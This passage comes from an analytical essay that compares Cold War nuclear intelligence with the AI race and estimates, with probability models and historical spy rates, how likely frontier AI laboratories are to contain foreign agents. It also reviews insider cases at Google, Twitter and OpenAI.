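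Photographs settled most of the argument. American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until one was shot down in May 1960. They found no large missile force, but photographed too little of the country to rule one out. Corona satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, could cover far more of it. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range, so analysts knew what to look for. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. According to Gresham, a military writer, the agencies also had help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who passed missile secrets to the West and was later executed. The new estimate of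 10 to 25 launchers was still too high, since the Soviet Union had only a handful in operation.

Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programmes that spring, and he did not reverse this when he learned that there was no gap. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The figures McNamara had been working from were reasonably accurate. In September 1961 analysts forecast that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and an estimate made two years later put the number at 105 to 120 for October 1963.

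McNamara argued in the same speech that security depends on preparing for the worst plausible case. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. Analysts could count launchers in satellite photographs but couldn't tell from them how many Moscow meant to build by 1966. In September 1961, the analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred, and that by about 1963 they might be able to add 100 or even 150 a year. A planner whose own missiles would take years to build could therefore accept the new count and still worry about how many launchers would follow.

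Domestic politics mattered too. The journalist David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that McNamara privately defended a figure of 950 missiles as the smallest he could take to Congress without being "murdered". According to Gresham, the head of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minutemen, which made 1,000 modest by comparison. Better intelligence presumably made 10,000 harder to defend, so it may have limited the build-up without preventing it.

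The Americans then told the Soviets what they knew. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a public speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than those of the Soviet Union. This exposed years of boasting by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach the United States. Historians still debate his reasons, which included protecting Fidel Castro's government, but many think he also wanted a quick way to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union expanded its long-range missile force during the rest of the decade faster than American analysts expected. *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the CIA's review of the period, attributes this error to a failure to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the Americans.

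### The war scare of 1983

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had been spying for Britain since 1974, was posted to London in 1982. He revealed that Moscow had ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices, in an operation known as RYaN. Many of the officers didn't believe in the threat, but they reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports then gave Moscow more reason to worry.

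In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Gordievsky reported that the KGB had sent its London station an urgent message about an alert at American bases. Soviet commanders also raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Gordievsky was describing how Soviet leaders saw the West, which satellites could not photograph, rather than how many weapons the Soviet Union had or how fast it was building more.

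British ministers took him seriously, and in 1984 their officials looked for ways to make NATO exercises less alarming to Moscow. In a speech on 16 January that year, President Reagan emphasised that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war. He later wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders genuinely feared the United States.

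How much of this was due to Gordievsky is disputed. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent, and that some of the alarm was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to more evidence, criticised that conclusion and warned that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles later argued in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for preparations to attack. Reagan had other reasons to soften his tone, including an election in 1984, and his officials had begun planning a more conciliatory speech before the exercise. Gordievsky's reports probably strengthened a change already under way.

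The change was also limited. The United States continued its military build-up and deployed new nuclear missiles in Western Europe on schedule. Western leaders mostly changed what they said and how they ran exercises, which required them to give up little. They also didn't have to reveal their source, because they could reassure a frightened rival without proving that it was frightened. This makes a secret report of a rival's fear easier to act on than evidence that a rival has broken an agreement.

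### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project mainly stole techniques, which helped the Soviet Union race to build its own bomb. The two most important were Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain, and Theodore Hall, an American who volunteered to spy in 1944 at 19. Both passed on the design of the implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction begins. They also described methods of separating uranium-235, the form used in bombs, from ordinary uranium. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff but gave Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material.

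Two sources had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which suggested that the plans were not an FBI trap. This mattered to Soviet managers who feared execution if the first test failed. The design also helped the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of good uranium ore. Britain and the United States had bought up much of the world's best ore, and what the Soviets had was better suited to making plutonium than to separating enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb. The Soviets tested a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949.

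The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the best estimates suggest the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved about two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), considers it an open question whether the stolen data saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, though he agrees that it spared them much uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more likely, since it's usually easier to check a design than to invent one, but it's still an informed judgement. Soviet physicists could use the material only because they were already very good.

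Within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the Americans published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that explained the main routes to a bomb but left out many details. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist, and spies supplied some of the missing details.

Stolen plans also show how fast a rival is moving, but for Stalin that was a reason to hurry. He already knew of the American project when President Truman mentioned a new weapon to him at Potsdam in July 1945, and he ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb after Hiroshima. He had learned that he was behind and had acquired some of the means to catch up. A government in that position has little reason to offer restraint, because a pause would preserve its rival's lead.

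Hall believed he was making the world safer. In 1944 he told Soviet intelligence that the Soviet Union should not be open to blackmail at a peace conference. Half a century later he suggested that an American monopoly might have led to nuclear war, perhaps against China in 1949 or the early 1950s. Nobody can rule that out, but having the bomb may also have made Stalin bolder. He had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. Even if Hall was right about deterrence, the theft didn't lead anyone to stop building weapons.

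The Americans also sped up when they learned of Soviet progress. In September 1949 one of their aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The CIA had thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, despite objections from many of its leading nuclear scientists.

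### Why the intelligence rarely led to restraint

In most of these cases, people used the intelligence to do what they already wanted to do. Rotblat wanted to stop if Germany had no bomb, but he could only remove himself from the project. Groves, who had much more influence, wanted to finish. President Eisenhower is the best example here of a leader using such intelligence to hold back. He already wanted to limit military spending, and the U-2 photographs strengthened his resistance to demands for a crash missile programme in the late 1950s. He couldn't publish the photographs without revealing the flights, so they did little to calm the public.

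It also mattered whether the observed side knew what its rival had seen. German scientists did not know that Alsos was tracking them, and Stalin's spies worked in secret, so neither discovery could lead to an exchange of promises. Gilpatric told the Soviets how much the Americans knew, but offered no limit on American missiles in return. In the 1972 agreements, by contrast, each side accepted limits and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

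Famous cases may be a biased sample, because a government that quietly cancelled a project after learning that its rival was far behind would leave a less dramatic record. Still, in both the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, the leader learned that it was well ahead and found a reason to continue, which suggests that good news about a rival does not lead to restraint by itself.

### How well the nuclear comparison applies to AI

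People who compare AI with nuclear weapons draw opposite lessons. Hastings-Woodhouse wants better intelligence on China so that the United States doesn't repeat the mistake of racing a rival that isn't close. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the same history in 2024 to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In a 2021 study of early attempts to put atomic energy under international control, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that the 1940s have much in common with the situation powerful AI could create. In both, governments face a technology that might transform the balance of power before they have agreed on rules for it.

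Others think AI is the wrong kind of technology for the comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. The Manhattan Project had one customer and one product, whereas AI companies have investors, paying users and domestic competitors. An American company that learned China was years behind would still have to worry about its American rivals. That makes the outcome of the missile gap, in which the leader kept building, seem more likely for AI.

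A model's abilities are also harder to judge from outside than a missile force was. Stolen AI techniques might be more useful than stolen bomb designs, because a thief with enough chips doesn't need to spend years producing plutonium. But if progress comes mainly from making known kinds of models larger, abstract ideas would be less useful to a thief than the Fuchs and Hall material was to the Soviet Union. The thief would still lack much of the practical judgement that researchers acquire by working together.

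AI developers might be more willing to slow down than the builders of the bomb were, because they may fear losing control of what they build. Groves had little reason to think that his bomb would escape his control, apart from the tiny risk of igniting the atmosphere. An AI company that has this fear about its own system could use a lead to make the system safer without giving up the project. That would be a much smaller concession than the one Rotblat asked of the Manhattan Project. We therefore can't infer from the nuclear cases how the leader in a race would behave if it were afraid of what it was building.

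The Soviet biological weapons programme is in some ways a closer match for AI, because its laboratories could pass as civilian ones and satellites could reveal little about the work inside. The Soviet Union greatly expanded the programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private and obtained visits to several of the laboratories, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Pasechnik's information led to diplomatic pressure instead of another arms race, but Britain and the United States had given up their own biological weapons decades earlier and had a treaty to invoke.

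## Why a large engineering workforce makes infiltration likely

A foreign intelligence service that wants to watch an AI programme from the inside needs only one employee who is willing to help. The more people the programme employs, the better the chance that one of them is. Suppose each of N employees is a foreign agent with probability p, independently of the others. Then all of them are honest with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one agent is

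1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a company's 3,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a foreign agent, the company would have three agents on average and a 95% chance of having at least one. The chance of having at least one would still be 26% if the odds per employee were 1 in 10,000, but only 3% if they were 1 in 100,000.

The leading laboratories have only recently become this large. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic's IPO prospectus allows a rough estimate of its size in 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of the year, and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5,000 employees, and the missing quarter's revenue would add a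 few hundred. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, reported that the leading companies had quickly added thousands of staff.

| Chance that any one employee is an agent (p) | 300 staff (Anthropic, 2023) | 770 staff (OpenAI, 2023) | 3,000 staff | 5,000 staff (Anthropic, 2026, roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 54% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 7% | 26% | 39% |
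| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% | 5% |

It isn't obvious whom to count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs more than 180,000 people, so even if only 1 in 10,000 were an agent, it would almost certainly have one somewhere, but most of its staff have nothing to do with its AI models. A payroll also leaves out former employees, some of whom may have passed on secrets while they were there, as well as contractors and cleaners. OpenAI tells its employees to wipe their whiteboards in case the kitchen and cleaning staff are compromised, according to the Journal's article.

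The bigger difficulty is estimating p. Moving down one row of the table changes the answer far more than any plausible revision to the headcount would, and no laboratory has published anything that would let an outsider calculate p.

### Jacob Coxon's 90%

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, said on the PBD podcast that China already had spies inside both companies. When the host, Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was, Coxon answered "90%". He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he publicly warned that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI without dealing properly with the risks.

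He offered no evidence for the claim, as 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes, citing a South China Morning Post report. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said staff discuss the subject among themselves, sometimes as a joke. He named nobody, said he did not want a witch-hunt, and acknowledged that he was not a specialist in security procedures. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible.

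Coxon's work gave him no special insight into counterintelligence. His colleagues' jokes about spies show that they find spies easy to imagine, but that would be true even if there were none. OpenAI's security team might know more, but it would have good reason not to tell the researchers. So his 90% estimate is best read as one well-placed person's guess.

Coxon's guess is still precise enough to check against other evidence. For a company with 3,000 employees to have a 90% chance of containing at least one agent, the chance p that any given employee is an agent must be about 1 in 1,300, which means an average of 2.3 agents. With 5,000 employees, p must be about 1 in 2,200. Coxon was talking about both companies, so the required p is slightly higher. If he was 90% sure that both had a spy, and the two cases were independent, each company would need a 95% chance of having one, and p would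 be about 1 in 1,000 at a company of 3,000. The cases are unlikely to be independent, though, since a service that can get someone into OpenAI can probably get someone into Anthropic.

Triolo's criticism has more force when one considers whom such a claim would put under suspicion. Antena 3, a Romanian news channel, reported that nearly 40% of the employees in American AI laboratories are Chinese. This misreads a figure from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37% from the United States, up from 27% and 31% three years earlier. MacroPolo counted researchers who had papers at a leading conference in 2022, grouped by the country of their first degree, not the staff of any laboratory.

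If 38% of a laboratory's staff came from China, and we unfairly assumed that every Chinese agent was among them, Coxon's figure of 1 in 1,300 for the whole company would become about 1 in 500 for this group. A manager who suspected all of them would be wrong about 499 in every 500. Coxon refused to stereotype people by nationality and, when Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian-American executive at OpenAI, said he did not think Chen was a spy.

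### How common known spies have been

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), by Katherine Herbig of the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), is the most complete record of American spies. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, about three new spies a year. The number of people with security clearances has varied from perhaps two million to five million since the 1980s. If we take three million as a fair round number, about one cleared person in a million became a known spy each year.

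Multiplying this by the average time a spy stays active gives p, the share who are spies at any given moment. Some of the spies in Herbig's data were caught at the first attempt, while others spied for decades. If the average was five years, about 15 were active at any time, or 1 in 200,000. (The true rate among cleared staff would be a little lower, because some of the 209 had no clearance.) At this rate, a company of 3,000 people would have a 1.5% chance of employing a spy. Coxon's figure for p is about 150 times higher.

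The Manhattan Project gives a very different answer. About ten people who worked on it are known to have spied for the Soviet Union, though the number depends on whether one includes people on the British and Canadian side, such as Alan Nunn May. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, which gives a rate of 1 in 12,500. But more than half a million people worked on it at some time, because turnover at the construction sites was very high, and counting all of them brings the rate below 1 in 50,000.

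Most of these people were builders and plant operators who did not know what they were making. The Los Alamos laboratory employed between two and three thousand people by 1945 and had four known spies: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Assuming a staff of 2,500, about 1 in 600 was a spy, twice the rate Coxon's claim requires.

| Where the rate comes from | Approximate rate | Chance of at least one spy among 3,000 staff |
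|---|---|---|
| Known American spies, set against cleared staff | 1 in 200,000 | 1.5% |
| Manhattan Project, everyone employed at the peak | 1 in 12,500 | 21% |
| Coxon's claim | 1 in 1,300 | 90% |
| Los Alamos laboratory | 1 in 600 | 99% |

The range is so wide that the answer depends mostly on which comparison is chosen. A frontier AI programme resembles Los Alamos in that both are fairly small, celebrated groups of researchers with a secret that a rival power badly wants. But Los Alamos is in the table because Soviet spies were there. A fair sample would also include the 1940s laboratories from which no spy is known to have taken anything, but nobody studies those. Los Alamos was also politically unusual. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and its agents there were communists or sympathisers who mostly spied out of conviction. China today has no comparable following among American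 engineers, although it can appeal to the patriotism or family ties of some people born in China.

### Why counts of caught spies are too low

All these rates count only the spies who have been exposed, often very late. In 1949, the public knew of no Soviet agents who had worked at Los Alamos. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the FBI arrested Greenglass that June. American codebreakers had identified Hall from Soviet telegrams, but the government couldn't use the telegrams in court without revealing that it could read them. Hall stayed free, and the public learned about him only in the mid-1990s. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes publicly identified Seborer in 2019. The number of known spies at one of the most thoroughly investigated laboratories in history was therefore still rising 74 years after the war, and it may rise further.

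George Koval, who worked at other Manhattan Project sites, remained unknown to the public for almost as long. He was born in Iowa, emigrated to the Soviet Union with his family, and came back as a trained agent of Soviet military intelligence. Most Americans first heard of him in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal.

Nobody knows how many spies are missing from the count. After the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee in October 2026 for allegedly planting a recording device, Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number, and it's in his interest for companies to worry. Prosecutors had not accused the employee of acting for a foreign government. If six spies escape for every one caught, the rate among cleared Americans rises from 1 in 200,000 to about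 1 in 29,000, and the chance that a company of 3,000 has at least one rises from 1.5% to 10%. Undetected spies alone could raise that chance to Coxon's 90% only if more than 99% of American spies had escaped detection, which is hard to believe even though successful spies go unseen.

So if Coxon is right, most of the difference must come from the companies. There are good reasons why their rate might be higher than the government's. People with clearances have been through background investigations, and in some cases polygraph tests, so the rate of 1 in 200,000 is for people who had already been screened. Coxon said that AI companies do not run background checks on employees, and according to NDTV's summary of his view, they have put fast recruitment of global talent ahead of such vetting. Clearance holders also include a great many soldiers and clerks in whom no foreign service has taken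 any interest, whereas nearly every researcher at a frontier laboratory knows something that a rival would pay for. And Herbig's figures cover only Americans, so they leave out foreign nationals, whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ in large numbers.

Money was a common motive among the Americans Herbig studied, many of whom were modestly paid and in debt. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tend to be rich or about to be, so an ordinary bribe would tempt them less, but wealth wouldn't protect them against blackmail or threats to relatives.

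### What happens when spies choose their targets

The formula treats agents as if they turned up by chance, like people with a rare blood group. Spies don't get jobs at AI laboratories by chance. A foreign service decides that it wants someone inside and keeps trying until it succeeds or gives up. Suppose it makes A serious attempts, each of which succeeds with probability s. The chance of at least one success is then

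1 − (1 − s)^A,

and the number of employees has dropped out. Twenty attempts with a 10% chance each give 88%, whether the company employs 300 people or 5,000. If each attempt has only a 2% chance, the result is 33%.

This is probably the best argument for Coxon's estimate. Twenty attempts with a 10% success rate would produce two agents on average. In a company of 3,000, that gives a p of 1 in 1,500, close to the figure his claim implies. Twenty attempts would not be many for a service with China's resources, but there is no public evidence for the 10% success rate.

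A large workforce makes infiltration easier. A company that hires hundreds of people a month has more openings for agents to apply for, less time to examine each applicant, and more employees with debts, grievances or relatives abroad. Somebody who asks about work that isn't his is also less likely to be noticed in a company of 5,000 than in one of 85, because he might just be new. A larger company doesn't necessarily contain more agents, though. If a foreign intelligence service would be satisfied with two, the chance that any given employee is an agent falls as the company grows. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells software for detecting insiders, told the Journal that the question is whether the laboratories' ability to manage the risk of infiltration is growing as fast as their workforces.

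The laboratories act as if someone is targeting them. In its listing documents, Anthropic warns that people could seek jobs under false identities to get at its secrets, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't an admission that either has happened. OpenAI's security training, according to the Journal, includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy. Other sessions cover people who offer money, listen in cafés, or try to seduce staff. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

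The playground scenario involves an employee who was honest when the company hired him. An intelligence service can recruit employees at any time, so p rises the longer they stay. If each of 3,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance *per year* of becoming an agent, the chance that at least one does is 26% in the first year and 59% within three years.

### Agents who know each other, and uncertainty about p

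Existing agents also tend to bring in new ones. The Army assigned Greenglass, a machinist, to Los Alamos without help from Moscow, and he became a spy because his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, was already running a network. Hall brought in a college friend, Saville Sax, as his courier. A recruit inside a laboratory can tell his handlers which colleagues are unhappy or short of money.

For the same average number of agents, this kind of clustering makes the presence of any agent *less* likely than the formula suggests. If a laboratory of 3,000 has three unconnected agents on average, the chance of at least one is 95%. If agents always come in groups of three, the laboratory has one group on average, and the chance falls to 63%. But the laboratory is worse off when it does have agents, because three who trust each other can do things that one cannot. Two of them could, for instance, defeat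 a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect, which people who use the formula often miss. If someone thinks p is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, they should work out the chance of an agent among 3,000 staff for each value, which is 95% or 3%, and average the results to get 49%. Averaging the two values of p first, to about 1 in 2,000, gives 78%, which is too high. To be 90% sure overall, as Coxon is, one has to be fairly confident that the low values of p are wrong. The record of known spies doesn't justify that much confidence, and Coxon gives no other reason for it.

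### Whether many people can keep a secret

The same formula appears in an argument about secrets in general. In "On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs" (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes asked how long a large conspiracy could last before somebody exposed it. If each of N people who know the secret has a probability p of giving it away in a given year, then 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of them does so that year. Grimes treated this as a constant rate of failure, so that the chance of exposure within t years is

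1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

He estimated p from three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. He settled on about 4 in a million per person per year, which he meant to be generous to the conspirators, and applied it to popular conspiracy theories. If the moon landings had been a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, the hoax would have had a 95% chance of being exposed in under four years. For a secret to have at least a 95% chance of lasting five years, no more than about 2,500 people could know it.

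The paper attracted a lot of publicity and some justified criticism. Readers noticed that in some of the published curves the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible, and Grimes issued a correction. A deeper problem is that all three secrets came out, and a sample without any successful conspiracies will make secrets look harder to keep than they are. The headcounts are also doubtful. For PRISM, Grimes used the agency's entire staff of about 30,000, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it. If fewer people knew, each must have been more likely to talk than the paper estimates. Tuskegee was barely a secret, since the researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals since the 1930s.

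There is no reason to expect p to be the same for every secret. At Grimes's rate, a laboratory with 3,000 employees would have a 1.2% chance of a leak each year, or about one leak every 80 years. But Reuters wrote about OpenAI's Strawberry project two months before the company released the resulting model. Someone who tells a journalist about a new product risks his job, while a participant in a crime risks prison and a spy in some countries risks his life. People talk more readily when they have less to lose, so a laboratory's schedule is likely to leak long before its weights do.

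Grimes's reasoning also applies to the spy. A dozen people might know that a particular engineer works for Beijing, all with strong reasons to keep quiet. If each had a 4 in a million chance of revealing it, he would almost never be exposed. In practice such secrets get out more often than that, usually because one of the people who know changes sides, as Oleg Gordievsky did. Still, one agent in a workforce of 3,000 is much easier to hide than the work they are all doing.

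### Biopreparat, an organisation that stayed closed

For about 15 years, the Soviet Union kept a far bigger secret than anything in an AI laboratory. Biopreparat, founded in 1973–74, was officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines, but it was also the centre of a biological weapons programme. At its height it employed around 30,000 people. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty banning such weapons, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the anthrax had leaked from a military plant and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Biopreparat's role remained secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected during a business trip to Paris in October 1989 and exposed the programme.

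Biopreparat is only weak evidence against Grimes. With 30,000 people and his value of p, the chance of exposure within 15 years is 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of the secret lasting that long. Far fewer than 30,000 people actually knew the secret. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the organisation who moved to the United States in 1992, described in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) the layers of cover stories that led many employees to believe they were working on vaccines or on defence against American weapons.

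Biopreparat is a more serious problem for the claim that a large workforce makes infiltration likely. It was several times larger than any frontier AI company, yet as far as anyone outside the intelligence services knows, no Western agent was working there before Pasechnik defected. If 1 in 1,300 of its roughly 30,000 employees had been agents, there would have been about 23. Even at 1 in 10,000, there would have been three on average, and only a 5% chance of none. The rate was therefore probably lower than 1 in 10,000, unless an agent has remained secret to this day, which the history of Los Alamos shows is possible.

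The West had good reason to want an agent in Biopreparat but hardly any way to get one. Biopreparat hired Soviet citizens whom the KGB had checked, housed many of them in restricted places, and let few travel abroad. A foreign service couldn't send a candidate to a job interview, and it would have struggled even to find out whom to approach. By contrast, anyone can apply to OpenAI, and its researchers put their names on papers, change employers often, and can be met in ordinary places such as playgrounds. Chinese laboratories are probably somewhere in between, since their staff also publish and go to conferences. An American company couldn't accept the loss of freedom, and probably of research quality, that came with Biopreparat's control over its staff.

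### From an agent in the building to stolen weights

Coxon brought up the spies to argue that an American lead in AI is worth little, because China could steal the advances at any moment and catch up. But stealing them takes more than having an agent in place. The agent has to work on something worth stealing or be able to reach it, be willing to take the risk, and get the material out. Some agents never manage any of this. The FBI arrested ten Russian agents in June 2010. Some had lived in the United States under false names for a decade or more, but prosecutors did not charge any of the ten with obtaining secrets.

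A company can be almost certain to employ a spy and still be quite unlikely to lose its model weights to one. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 of a company's 3,000 employees is an agent, so the chance that it employs at least one is 95%. If 200 of the staff can get at the weights, the chance that at least one of them is an agent is 18%. That agent would still have to copy terabytes of data past the limits on outgoing traffic and, at a company like Anthropic, persuade a second person to approve the access. If one in four agents with access could do this, the chance that an insider steals the weights is about 5%.

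The 5% is too low if the foreign service is competent, because it would try to recruit from the 200 people with access rather than place agents at random. If, on average, half of the three expected agents were in that group, the chance that it contained at least one would rise to 78%, and the chance of theft to 31%. Both the half and the one in four are invented figures. If the service knows who has access, the size of the group therefore matters less than it seems to, though a smaller group is easier to watch.

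An agent outside the 200 can still help hackers steal the weights. He can describe the network to them, tell them which security staff are careless, or connect a device to a machine they cannot reach from outside. Hackers may also succeed without an agent's help. Coxon said in the same interview that China could hack the companies at any time. If he is right, the weights are about as vulnerable whether or not he is also right about the spies.

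A spy needs much less access to learn how fast a company is progressing. Most of the company might know the date of the next big training run, or that the last one was disappointing. A spy in almost any department could report either, so the 95% figure applies here almost unchanged.

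## What the known insider cases at technology companies show

Five public cases at American technology companies give some idea of what kind of insider a company should expect and how to notice one. Two concern Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, who could see private data about critics of Saudi Arabia. In a third, Linwei Ding copied designs for Google's AI data centres while starting a company in China. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of bugging a meeting room at OpenAI, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued an engineer who had taken a job at OpenAI. Only Abouammo has been convicted of acting as a foreign agent, and he didn't work on AI.

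### Saudi Arabia's sources at Twitter

Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 and managed its relations with prominent users in the Middle East. Through this work he met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. The aide gave him a luxury watch in London in December 2014, and Abouammo then began looking up the contact details of a critic of the royal family. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars in return, Mint reports.

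He left Twitter in 2015 before anyone there had caught him. FBI agents questioned him in 2018, and prosecutors charged him the following year. In 2022 a jury found him guilty and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter's systems running. He met the same aide in May 2015, and prosecutors say that over the next six months he looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him. Twitter suspended him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He left before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested the case against him. In 2026, prosecutors cited his escape when they asked a judge to keep Alfozan in custody, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

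Neither man had anything that would help a rival build AI, but the aide's method would work just as well at an AI laboratory. He looked for employees whose accounts could already open the records he wanted, so he didn't need to get anyone hired. He met the first of them through ordinary business.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 to study, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he worked on technology for Google's AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account, and within a year he had taken more than 1,000. They described Google's own AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single machine. This was an unusual kind of technique theft.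 The files contained no model, but they would have helped somebody build the data centre to train one.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted the contents of files into a note-taking application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Prosecutors linked him to two Chinese companies. Rongshu, a start-up, wanted him as its chief technology officer, and he founded the other, Zhisuan, in 2023. He did not tell Google about either. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors on a stage in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2026). The same month he circulated a document that described the company as having experience with Google's platform and only needing to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China, an intern used his identity card so that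 he would seem to be at the office.

The indictment says Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when it noticed him uploading more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted what he had taken. He resigned later that month. Google heard about the pitch in Beijing only after that. It then checked his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had gone unnoticed for about 19 months.

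A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. His lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the same documents, and that nobody had shown he used them commercially, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but if that many people did have access, they could have stolen the documents too.

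In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only in late 2023, months after the copying those counts covered. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts. He considered the usual range of zero to six months too light.

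Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof in a criminal court, so they don't restore what the judge threw out, and the legal position is still that Ding stole for a business of his own.

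### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting oral communications, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

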